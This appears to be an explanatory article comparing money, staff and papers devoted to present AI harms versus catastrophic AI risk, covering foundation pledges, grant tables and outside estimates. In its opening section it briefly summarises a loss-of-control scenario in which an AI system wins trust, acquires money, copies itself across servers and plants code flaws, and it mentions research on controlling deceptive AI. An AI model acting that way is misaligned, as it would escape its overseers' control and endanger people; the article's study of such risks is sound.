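# Measuring funding and research effort on present AI harms and catastrophic AI risk

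## The two agendas and the ways of measuring them

Research and advocacy on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) fall roughly into two agendas. One deals with present AI harms, the damage that AI systems already in use do through discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation, fraud and loss of privacy. The other deals with catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, through misuse or the system's own behaviour. Foundations, governments, universities and AI companies fund both, and people on each side say theirs gets too little support. The dispute is partly about values, which no count can settle, and partly about how much money, how many staff and how many papers each agenda has, which several researchers and funders have tried to add up.

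### What each agenda covers

Two much-cited cases of present harm come from health care and computer vision. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported that a health algorithm used in the United States referred Black patients for extra care less often than their needs warranted. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis software made more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on other people. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro count both among the well-documented harms that AI systems have done to Black people.

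The usual examples of catastrophic AI risk are an engineered epidemic and a loss of control over AI. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues for taking the first seriously. It was published by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The piece cites a survey in which subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, estimated that an AI system able to match top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic fivefold by 2028. Coefficient Giving says leading models reached some of those capabilities within months.

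Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, describe two ways people might lose control of AI. In the first, an AI system with an undesirable goal could win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers as computer worms do, and plant security flaws in code for later use. In the second, which is less dramatic, companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI because human checking costs too much, and then cannot take them back.

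Writers often use "AI ethics" for work on present harms and "AI safety" for work on catastrophic risk. This usage has some basis in the fields' origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety research to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about machines far more intelligent than people, and ethics research to the study of fairness, accountability and transparency in working systems. But the labels fit the two agendas poorly. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed research, found a great deal of safety work on practical problems of current systems, such as keeping a model reliable when someone tampers with its inputs.

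The mismatch appears even under a narrow definition of safety. Silva used a language model to sort papers from ten conferences, and defined safety in terms of misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Of the 2,182 papers that qualified, only 28 (1.3 per cent) were mainly about control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. That count probably understates the effort on catastrophic risk, because many people study interpretability (how a model works inside) or scalable oversight (how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors) out of fear of a loss of control, and those papers were counted in other categories. The 4,226 ethics papers in the same data were also unevenly distributed. Nearly two-thirds were mainly about fairness or privacy, while 27 were mainly about surveillance and policing and 58 about labour and data work.

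The communities behind the labels also overlap. Campos and Schiff note in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that people in both may worry about manipulation, misinformation, privacy and job losses. They distinguish the extreme-risk community by its attention to catastrophe and its leaning towards technical research.

### The rival claims of neglect

Critics on the ethics side complain that money for catastrophic risk has bought influence over universities and policy. "The conversation is just hijacked," said Gebru, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, in Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). The article reports that Open Philanthropy had put "nearly half a billion dollars" into a pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI. More than $1.5 million of Open Philanthropy's money went to two Stanford academics to launch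 an initiative on existential risk, and a new fellowship could pay student organisers up to $80,000 a year.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, makes the same complaint but cites a different figure, $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources". Effective altruism is the movement that compares good causes by how much good a dollar does in each, and longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in decisions today. On policy, the paper points to a fellow whom Open Philanthropy's programme placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. The case shows that an inexpensive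 grant can place someone close to a powerful policymaker, but not that the fellow changed anything.

Silva makes the newest version of the complaint, that AI safety has shifted political attention away from present harms "through political and monetary influence". Silva counts papers as evidence but does not measure the money.

People who worry about catastrophe reply that their subject gets almost nothing. Bengio and colleagues estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are on safety, and they ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) had put the share at about 2 per cent of papers at top machine-learning conferences. Coefficient Giving calls efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded". It says philanthropists gave roughly $9 billion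 to $15 billion to climate work in 2023, about twenty times its estimate for AI safety and security in 2024, which implies an AI figure of about $450 million to $750 million. Its post is an appeal to donors by the field's largest funder, so the choice of comparison deserves some suspicion.

A more ambitious approach uses economics to estimate how much spending the risk would justify. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5 per cent of GDP every year to reduce it could be justified. Every existing budget is tiny by this measure, but the result depends on the 1 per cent figure and on whether the spending would lower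 the risk.

The complaints do not contradict each other, because they rest on different comparisons. Gebru and AlgorithmWatch compare one agenda with the other, while Bengio and Coefficient Giving compare safety with the rest of AI research, with climate philanthropy or with the size of the danger. In the research literature, too, Roytburg and Miller found that both communities "warn of insufficient investment". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe a continuing struggle over scarce funding and public attention.

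Whether one side's gain is the other's loss is a separate question. It is central to what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, that a focus on unlikely extinction draws talent, money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Funding for catastrophic risk takes money from work on present harms only if the donor would otherwise have paid for that work. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy told the Anchorage Daily News that algorithmic racism deserves a robust response, and that the foundation chose the theoretical risks because they "were not garnering sufficient attention from others". If the foundation would otherwise have spent the money on pandemic preparedness, AI ethics lost no funding. Attention is harder to expand, since a legislature has only so many days for hearings on AI.

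Both sides appeal to neglectedness, which in its plain meaning is how few resources a problem receives. People use it as a guide to how much good additional resources would do. Campos and Schiff illustrate the reasoning with a researcher who takes up a question that ten other teams are already pursuing. If she had not taken it up, one of those teams might well have found her results.

### Money, people and papers

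Funding can be measured in a common unit, but much of it never becomes public. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people who seek or give grants, lists Coefficient Giving at $400 million for 2025. That figure covers only public grants, and the compiler does not know how much the grantmaker gave privately. Grant records also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety and ethics staff. A dollar also buys different amounts of work depending on the project, because a laboratory that runs large models needs expensive computing power, whereas an investigation of working conditions mostly needs salaries.

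Counting people avoids the problem of prices. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full working time or part-time work that adds up to it. It is hard to decide whom to count under each agenda. An engineer who makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests may also be making it less racist, and her job title isn't enough to determine how to divide her time between the two. Outsiders often rely on indirect evidence instead. Loi and colleagues found fewer research openings on societal impacts than on speculative scenarios in Anthropic and OpenAI job advertisements in August 2025, but vacancies show where a company wants to grow, not how many people it already has.

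Most of the large comparisons count papers, which are easy to collect. Counting authors can give a different result. In Roytburg and Miller's conference data, papers purely on ethics slightly outnumber papers purely on safety, 2,959 to 2,874, but pure safety has about a third more authors, presumably because its papers list more authors each. Counting papers also gives a short workshop paper the same weight as one based on three years of fieldwork.

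A bigger problem is that counting papers misses work that never becomes a paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their ethics papers from the proceedings of two conferences. No peer-reviewed conference deals exclusively with AI safety, so they assembled the safety papers from an earlier collection and the output of 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. They left out blog posts, where much recent safety work first appears. They ended with 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. These totals are close because of how they built the collection, and don't measure the relative size of the two fields. Paper counts also miss research that companies keep private. Semafor reported in 2024 that large technology firms had been publishing less since ChatGPT's release and keeping most breakthroughs to themselves. Much work on present harms takes the form of journalism, lawsuits and campaigns,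 and a count of conference papers misses nearly all of it.

### Pledges, totals and shares

A pledge is a public promise of future spending, often over several years. A grant awarded is a decision to give a stated sum to a stated recipient. Money paid has actually reached that recipient, perhaps in yearly instalments. Reports on AI funding mix these three measures. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, at nothing for 2025 and an expected $250 million for 2026. The compiler estimated the 2026 figure from $130 million of grants already announced and a plan to give away $1 billion across all causes. The bulletin lists the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund at $10 million, which is a third of what the fund has raised over three years; how much it has paid out is unreported. The bulletin also warns that rows overlap because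 some funders give to others on the list, so adding a gift to a fund and the fund's own grants counts the same money twice.

The period a figure covers matters as much, because a figure can be a funder's spending in one year or its total since it began. AlgorithmWatch doesn't say what period its $336 million covers. The number comes from an overview published in 2023 and is close to the $330 million that Campos and Schiff give as Open Philanthropy's cumulative grants by that year, from a programme that started in 2016. It is therefore almost certainly a cumulative total, equivalent to an average of $40 million to $50 million a year. Coefficient Giving's public grants for 2025 alone exceed $336 million. A reader who takes $336 million for one year's spending would greatly overstate funding in the early period, and a reader who takes it for the present scale of the field would understate current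 funding.

Even when a total's dates are given, it depends on which grants are included. The Anchorage Daily News figure of "nearly half a billion dollars" is for the same funder and year as the $330 million, but the article gives no starting date or list of grants. A single recipient could account for much of the difference. For example, Semafor reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, and one person may count a technology policy centre as AI risk funding while another does not.

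Telling new money from old is harder still. Suppose a foundation has supported digital-rights groups for ten years, moves those grants into an AI programme and announces the total. The announcement is accurate, but the groups have no more money than before. Labels can also change without an announcement. Semafor noted that by 2024 the meaning of "AI safety" had widened to include subjects such as bias, so a fairness grant could be counted as a safety grant even if the work it funded stayed the same. Occasionally, a new grant increases a group's funding by more than the grant itself. Coefficient Giving says that many of its grantees want only a minority of their income from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can lead to about one more dollar from the grantee's main donor.

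The last choice is which total to use as the denominator. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept 6,442 that concerned safety, ethics or both. The 2,874 papers on safety alone make up 45 per cent of the papers on the two agendas and 2.8 per cent of all the papers collected. The 2,959 papers on ethics alone make up 46 per cent and 2.9 per cent. Someone could use the smaller denominator to argue that safety takes up nearly half of the research, or the larger one to argue that it is neglected, and the arithmetic would be correct either way.

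The numerator also depends on what counts as safety research. Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory, part of the same centre, estimated in 2024 that safety made up 2 per cent of AI research, using a definition that went beyond existential risk, as Semafor reported. Some of the papers counted may well be about present harms, so the figure cannot be used as an estimate of the work on catastrophic risk.

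## The foundation coalitions of 2023 and 2025

Ten American foundations announced in November 2023 that they had committed more than $200 million to public-interest AI, their name for work that steers AI towards democratic, civil-rights, labour and community aims. In October 2025 a coalition with many of the same members announced $500 million over five years under the name Humanity AI. Both sums are pledges, and the grants behind them are much harder to find than the announcements. People who want to show that work on present harms has wealthy backers are likely to quote both figures.

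### The 2023 commitment

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first sum on 1 November 2023, while visiting Britain for an AI safety summit. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) lists the ten foundations as the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Democracy Fund, the Ford Foundation, the Heising-Simons Foundation, the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation, Omidyar Network, Open Society Foundations and the Wallace Global Fund. The foundations also agreed to form a network to coordinate new giving.

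The foundations adopted five aims that Harris had set out: to protect democracy and rights, to use AI for public benefit, to give workers more power over how AI changes their jobs, to make AI companies more transparent and accountable, and to support international rules. Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023) contains the ten foundations' joint statement, with examples for each aim. Some examples address present harms, such as holding companies accountable for racial bias, but others, such as redesigning computer science education, are meant to increase the technology's benefits, so even the total from a complete list of the grants would overstate what the ten spent on present harms.

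The aims did not rule out work on catastrophic risk. Michele Lawrence Jawando, then a senior vice president at Omidyar Network, wrote of steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms", and the foundations mentioned threats to international security. They also listed interpretability alongside transparency and accountability, but their examples under that heading were about bias, monopoly and the power of technology companies, not the inner workings of models.

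The foundations gave no start or end date for the $200 million, and the participants described it differently. The White House said the foundations had "collectively committed" the money, while the joint statement said they were "collectively contributing" it. The Kapor Foundation said the ten were "deploying" it, and Mozilla (2023) wrote that they would focus their grantmaking on the five aims "in the coming years". The White House's summary of Harris's speech, *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*, called the sum an "unprecedented $200 million funding pledge". By contrast, the MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* said the participants were "already investing more than $200 million" towards the same priorities.

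MacArthur's wording is probably the most accurate, since it was a member and gained no publicity by describing its own money as old. The other members' accounts are consistent with that wording. The joint statement described its examples as "ongoing work" that built on years of investment. Mozilla said it would continue three existing projects: a programme to teach ethics to technologists, a public collection of voice recordings, and a project on tools for auditing algorithms. Kapor praised a long list of organisations it already supported but gave no sum for any of them. Some of the $200 million may have been new, but nobody has published how much.

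The yearly rate also can't be calculated without the missing dates. If the $200 million covered two years, the ten foundations were giving $100 million a year, the same as Humanity AI's later average, but if it covered five years, they were giving $40 million a year.

Very little of the $200 million can be traced to named grants with stated amounts. The NonProfit Times reported in *10 Philanthropies Pledge $200M To AI Public Interest Initiative* that no details of how the funds would be distributed were available by its deadline. The clearest record comes from the Heising-Simons Foundation, one of the smaller contributors. *Philanthropies Launch $200 Million Initiative to Support Responsible Use and Innovation* (Cino and Perkins, 2023), written for the foundation, says that its technology fund had awarded over $3 million in 2023 to recipients including the Center on Race & Digital Justice,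 the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and the Algorithmic Justice League. Gebru founded DAIR and Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, so this money did reach well-known critics of present harms. It is about 1.5 per cent of $200 million, and the foundation had already awarded it when Harris spoke.

A later announcement shows how hard it would be to trace the rest. In May 2024, the Kapor Foundation's *National Funders Commit $25M* (2024) announced that the foundation, Omidyar Network and the San Francisco Foundation would jointly fund organisations working on equity in AI. Kapor and Omidyar belonged to the Harris coalition, but they presented this money as a response to an order by California's governor, Gavin Newsom. Their share could be part of the $200 million, an addition to it, or a mix of both.

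American foundations list their grants in annual tax returns, so a researcher could add up what the ten gave to AI work. But the returns become public long after the grants are made, and they don't show which grants a foundation counted towards the commitment.

### How Humanity AI works

Humanity AI has a stated period and a clearer structure. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (14 October 2025) names Omidyar and MacArthur as co-chairs. The other eight founders are the Doris Duke Foundation, Ford, the Lumina Foundation, Kapor, the Mellon Foundation, Mozilla, Packard and the Siegel Family Endowment.

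Each member promised to make grants in at least one of five broad areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Under humanities and culture, the coalition wants to protect artists' work from theft, which is a present harm by any definition. Under education, it wants students to benefit from AI as well as avoid harm from it, so a member could meet its obligation entirely with grants for better teaching software.

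The founders' examples of security concerns are mostly about ordinary safety, even though security sounds like the area closest to catastrophic risk. The MacArthur Foundation mentioned driverless cars and automated decisions about credit, and Omidyar Network mentioned risks to critical sectors such as climate and energy. Some security grants may still be relevant to catastrophic risk, since an attack on a power grid could kill a great many people, but neither foundation named loss of control over AI or engineered epidemics as a concern.

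Part of Humanity AI's money goes into a pooled fund that several foundations control jointly. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that manages giving for other donors, holds the fund and acts as Humanity AI's fiscal sponsor, meaning that it lends the project its legal status and handles its administration. The rest consists of "aligned" grants, which each foundation makes from its own budget in one of the five areas. According to Fast Company's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*, an interview with the presidents of the project's two co-chair organizations, members make those grants with input from the group.

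Humanity AI's job advertisement *Executive Director* describes a steering committee of funders that sets the overall direction and a wider group that helps shape both the pooled and the aligned giving. The coalition did not give the size of the pool in its launch statement or in its later announcements of grants and staff. *Humanity AI's First $18M* (Griffin, 2026), a blog post for a company that sells grant-finding software, calls the coalition a "$500 million pooled fund", but the $500 million is the total for both kinds of giving, and the pool could be a small part of it.

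The founders compare their spending with the AI industry's. Fast Company noted that $500 million is a quarter of the first funding round of one start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, told the magazine that even all $9 billion of his foundation's assets would not come close to what technology companies and their investors are putting in. Public-interest work will look neglected by that comparison whatever the foundations do, just as safety research looks neglected when Coefficient Giving compares it with climate philanthropy.

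### How much of the money was new

Six foundations belong to both coalitions: Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Packard. Democracy Fund, Heising-Simons, Open Society and Wallace were only in the 2023 coalition, and Doris Duke, Lumina, Mellon and Siegel are only in the 2025 one. The 2023 commitment has no end date, so a grant that MacArthur made in late 2025 could count towards both commitments. Adding the two sums therefore doesn't show that foundations have put $700 million into public-interest AI.

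There is more evidence of new money in the 2025 coalition than in the 2023 one. The 2025 coalition promised "new investments" from the start, and the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* puts these at more than $500 million over five years. MacArthur also created AI Opportunity, a programme on AI and the workforce, and advertised for a director. The pooled fund is also new and has its own staff.

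The phrase "new investments" doesn't rule out relabeled old grants. A member could renew its support for an AI project and report the grant as aligned, and the launch statement doesn't specify whether that would count as new.

Calculating how much of the $500 million is new money requires knowing how much the ten foundations gave to public-interest AI each year before October 2025. If they gave $40 million a year, the pledged average of $100 million a year would add $60 million a year, or $300 million over five years. If they gave $80 million a year, only $100 million of the pledge would be new. The coalition has not given this baseline, and the 2023 figure can't be used instead because it has no time period and covers a different set of foundations.

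### The first awards

The pooled fund announced its first grants on 12 May 2026, but the published summaries are inconsistent. The total was "more than $18 million", of which $10 million was for an open call for applications that had not yet begun. The other $8 million went to what the coalition called "12 inaugural grantee organizations". Griffin wrote that twelve organizations received $500,000 each and that a $3 million grant for a project called AI Civics was separate. Those grants would total $9 million with AI Civics or $6 million without it, neither of which matches the $8 million.

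The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* has the fullest list, which resolves the conflict. It lists ten organisations receiving $500,000 each, or $5 million, and AI Civics brings the total to $8 million. Data & Society, a research institute, leads AI Civics with the Digital Public Library of America as its partner, and counting those two gives twelve organisations. The coalition does not explain this count, but no other reading fits both of its figures.

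The coalition caused some of the confusion. It introduced the $3 million as being "in addition to the organizational grants", which sounds like an addition to the $8 million. Its members also listed different numbers of the $500,000 recipients as examples. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) names seven, and the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) names nine.

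The table sorts recipients by the Ford Foundation's stated purpose for each grant or, where that is vague, by the organisation's usual work.

| Recipient | Award | Purpose of the grant | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | $500,000 | Policy research on AI's effects on labour, climate and government | Present harms |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | $500,000 | Advocacy for civil rights and liberties | Present harms |
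| Center on Resilience & Digital Justice | $500,000 | Accountability and repair for digital and AI harms | Present harms |
| DAIR | $500,000 | Research with affected communities | Present harms |
| Pulitzer Center | $500,000 | Support for journalists who report on AI | Present harms |
| TechEquity | $500,000 | Holding technology companies to account for their economic effects | Present harms |
| Council on Foreign Relations | $500,000 | Analysis and public discussion of major AI policy questions | General governance |
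| Partnership on AI | $500,000 | Joint research by companies, academics, media and civil society | General governance |
| Student Defense | $500,000 | Guidance for colleges that adopt AI | General governance |
| Data & Society, with the Digital Public Library of America | $3 million | AI Civics: meetings in libraries about how communities want AI used | General governance |
| Kinfolk Tech | $500,000 | Art and technology about collective memory | Neither |

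By this sorting, six recipients work mainly on present harms and received $3 million. Five work on general AI governance and received $4.5 million, two-thirds of it through AI Civics. Kinfolk Tech's grant fits neither group. Several placements are debatable. The Pulitzer Center's reporters could investigate an AI company's plans for much more powerful systems, and the meetings in libraries may be mostly about surveillance or jobs.

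None of the twelve grantees received money for a purpose that mentions catastrophic risk. The Council on Foreign Relations and Partnership on AI are the most likely to do work relevant to it, since anyone who studies the largest policy questions about AI will encounter the danger of losing control of AI. Counting both grants as catastrophic-risk funding would bring that category to $1 million, an eighth of the awards. The classification of the governance grants has a larger effect on the estimate of what foundations spend on present harms, which is $3 million if all of those grants are excluded and $7.5 million if all are included.

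Coalition members had supported some recipients long before the 2026 grants. Heising-Simons and Kapor both named DAIR in accounts of their giving in 2023, and Kapor also named TechEquity under its earlier name. Both foundations named the Center on Race & Digital Justice, apparently an earlier name for the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice. The 2026 grants may well have increased these groups' budgets, but if an earlier funder cut its own grant because the pool was now funding the group, the increase would be smaller than the award.

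### The pledge and the grants so far

Five hundred million dollars over five years averages $100 million a year. The money that can be traced to named recipients includes the pool's $8 million and $10 million in aligned grants that MacArthur announced. MacArthur's grants are separate from the $10 million open call.

MacArthur's grants went to eight organisations. AI Now, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics received $2 million each. New America, the Pulitzer Center and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth received $1 million each, and Data & Society and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group received $500,000 each. Few of these grants are plainly about present harms. The Pulitzer Center's grant is plainly about them, because it pays for a network of journalists who report on what AI does to people. The Washington Center's grant is nearly so, since the center will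 measure AI's effects on workers and the economy. Brookings will help policymakers understand AI, and the London School of Economics will hold a global forum on AI and social science. AI Now's grant is for work on national security and New America's is partly for work on geopolitics, so either might touch on catastrophic risk.

The London grant also shows how loosely a member can interpret "aligned". MacArthur counts this grant to a British university towards Humanity AI, which describes its purpose as supporting work based in the United States.

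The pool and MacArthur together account for $18 million in named grants. That is 18 per cent of the pledge's annual average and less than 4 per cent of the full $500 million. Including the open call would raise the figure to $28 million, but the call's money had no recipients when the coalition announced it. The coalition said on 29 July 2026, in Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026), that it was still preparing the call and expected to announce it later that summer. The call will cover education, labour and the economy, and humanities and culture, but not democracy or security.

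The shortfall does not show that the foundations are breaking their promise. They never said they would spend equal amounts each year, and the pool was not due to make grants until 2026. Goldberg, who had led research at Google's Jigsaw unit, did not become the first executive director until July of that year. More importantly, the $18 million includes separate giving by only one of the ten members. If each of the others had made $10 million in aligned grants, the coalition would have reached $100 million without the pool. The Ford Foundation alone has an endowment of $16 billion, so its ordinary grant lists could include much of the missing money.

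Fast Company's interview suggests that such grants may exist. It named the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Berkeley Labor Center among the groups that Humanity AI planned to fund. Neither is among the pool's first recipients or on MacArthur's list. Another member may have funded them directly, or the plan may have changed. A single public list of aligned grants, with dates and amounts, would settle this and most of the other doubts about the $500 million. Without one, $18 million is only a minimum for what the coalition has awarded.

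The OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund has the opposite weakness, because its grants are easy to trace but hard to classify. *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that the foundation launched the fund with $50 million in September 2025 and awarded $40.5 million of it that December to 208 American community organisations, about $195,000 each on average. It has since granted the remaining $9.5 million. In *Committing to communities* (2026), the foundation promises a further $50 million for 2026 to help nonprofits use AI in their own work and serve their communities.

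Although the fund shares much of Humanity AI's language about communities shaping AI, the December grants were unrestricted. A recipient could spend them on rent or staff, and a food bank that uses the money to buy a chatbot is not researching discrimination or surveillance. Adding the fund's $100 million to a total for work on present harms would make that work look much better funded than it is.

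## Philanthropic spending on catastrophic AI risk

A few funders, most of them close to effective altruism, provide most of the philanthropic money for work on catastrophic AI risk. Several publish their grants, so outsiders can trace a much larger share of this money than of the foundation coalitions' pledges. The total was roughly $80 million in 2023 and nearly $500 million in 2025, according to estimates that used different methods. It could exceed $1.5 billion in 2026, but that figure combines grants, plans and guesses.

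### McAleese's estimate

Stephen McAleese published the best-known outside count of philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2023 and updated it in January 2025. He added up the AI safety grants in the databases of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and three other funders. These were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn; the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, many of them to individuals; and the FTX Future Fund, which existed only in 2022. McAleese put several large gifts from cryptocurrency donors in a separate category.

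He counted only work on the risks of advanced AI, such as human extinction, and explicitly left out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on the labour market, so his total can't show whether present harms or catastrophic risks get more money. The total also depends on his choice of funders, which were mainly effective-altruist funds and the leading AI companies. If a health foundation paid for a study of how AI might help someone build a pathogen, his total would not include it.

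Open Philanthropy supplied about 40 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 and gave it $3.1 million in 2023. To avoid counting that money twice, McAleese excluded Open Philanthropy's gifts to the fund and counted the fund's own grants.

By one estimate, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund spent about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund gave away $6.67 million that year, and an estimated two-thirds of its grants, totaling about $4.3 million, concerned AI safety. Together, the three spent about $80 million on AI safety.

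McAleese also reported that Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety since it began making grants, or 12 per cent of its total giving. AlgorithmWatch's complaint is based on this cumulative figure.

Yearly figures vary widely because Open Philanthropy often makes large grants that last several years. In 2021 it gave $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, for five years of work. A count by award date puts all $11 million in 2021 and nothing in the next four years, although the group could spend $2.2 million in each of the five years. A few such grants can account for much of a year's total. Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000, but the average was $1.67 million. An average over several years better reflects what researchers had to spend.

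McAleese thought his main count was probably too low, since it left out smaller funds, universities, companies and most individual donors. The largest omission was a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million that the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, received in 2021. The gift was nearly twice as large as Open Philanthropy's total AI safety grants through 2023. Counting it as spending in 2021 would have been misleading, because the institute kept most of it for later. But if the institute spent a tenth of a $500 million endowment each year, that would add $50 million to the annual count, more than Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023.

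Spending at universities was harder to estimate. McAleese put academic work not paid for by effective-altruist funders at between $220,000 and $64 million a year. The low figure covers only academics who belong to the effective altruism movement, while the high one includes others whose research is relevant. He settled on about $1 million for an ordinary year. Using the top of the range instead would have raised the 2023 total by about 80 per cent.

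### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund shows how quickly total funding can change when it depends on one donor. The fund began in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and from his associates. McAleese estimated that it awarded about $32 million to AI safety by August. At that rate, it would have given more to AI safety in a year than Open Philanthropy did in 2023. Its grants included $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a Cornell University mathematician, for theoretical work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

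FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund closed that month. Many grantees had to return money they had received in the previous three months, so McAleese excluded grants made after 1 August. He warned that even $32 million might be too high, because the fund may never have paid some of the grants in its database.

The collapse also hurt people who had received nothing from FTX. Some had left their jobs to start AI safety organisations because funding looked plentiful, and they then competed with existing groups for the remaining funders' money. A count of 2022 grants would make it look like a good year for the field, although by December many organisations were worse off than they had expected in the summer.

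### The funders in 2025 and 2026

The AI safety funder bulletin of July 2026 covers most current funders. Many of its figures are the compiler's best guesses from public information. The table uses Coefficient Giving's own totals and takes the other figures from the bulletin.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Its own forecast of new commitments |
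| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Twice the rise in its running total from January to June |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | The compiler's estimate from grants and plans |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Midpoint of an announced range |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million | Its first round of grants |
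| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | The compiler's guess |

These figures add up to $486 million for 2025 and about $1.77 billion for 2026. Longview and the OpenAI Foundation account for a third of the 2026 sum, and their figures are among the least certain. The smaller funders in the bulletin would add less than $25 million in either year. One of them, the Long-Term Future Fund, is changing its leadership, and the compiler estimates its spending at only $3 million.

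Coefficient Giving accounted for more than 70 per cent of the 2025 total, so the field still depends heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna. That dependence may be weakening, as Coefficient Giving says that donors other than the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, supplied more than $200 million of the money it directed to all causes in 2025.

Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and supporting new groups) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Much of the increase comes from very large grants. The biggest is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

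Large multi-year grants again make a year's commitments differ from its spending. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to deceive people, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together these grants come to at least $138 million in commitments but only about $58 million a year. Commitments of $1 billion in 2026 will therefore pay for a good deal of work in 2027 and 2028, and a fall in new commitments next year would not necessarily mean that the field had less to spend.

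The bulletin's compiler arrived at a higher figure for Coefficient Giving in 2025, $400 million, despite counting only public grants. The figure is probably higher because the compiler combined the grantmaker's AI fund with a second fund for global catastrophic risks in general, which can pay for work on other dangers. The AI fund, *Navigating Transformative AI*, is also broad. The risks it addresses include "drastic societal change" as well as misuse and loss of control.

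Coefficient Giving counts biosecurity separately, at $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. Some of that money presumably guards against epidemics that someone might engineer with AI's help, so excluding all of it makes the total for catastrophic AI risk too low. Including all of it would make the total too high, since better vaccines and disease monitoring also help against natural epidemics.

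The amount a funder spends also depends on how many grantmaking staff it has. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled over about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, when the grantmaker hires one person fewer, millions of dollars usually "sit in an account for another year". Low spending in a year when a funder is short of staff is weak evidence that donors neglected the problem, because the money was available but nobody had time to assess the proposals.

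The Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving has hardly grown. It made 89 grants worth about $35 million in 2025, compared with McAleese's figure of $30 million for 2023, and plans to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Tallinn wants some of the fund's money to support restrictions on AI, including liability laws, speed limits on development and off-switches.

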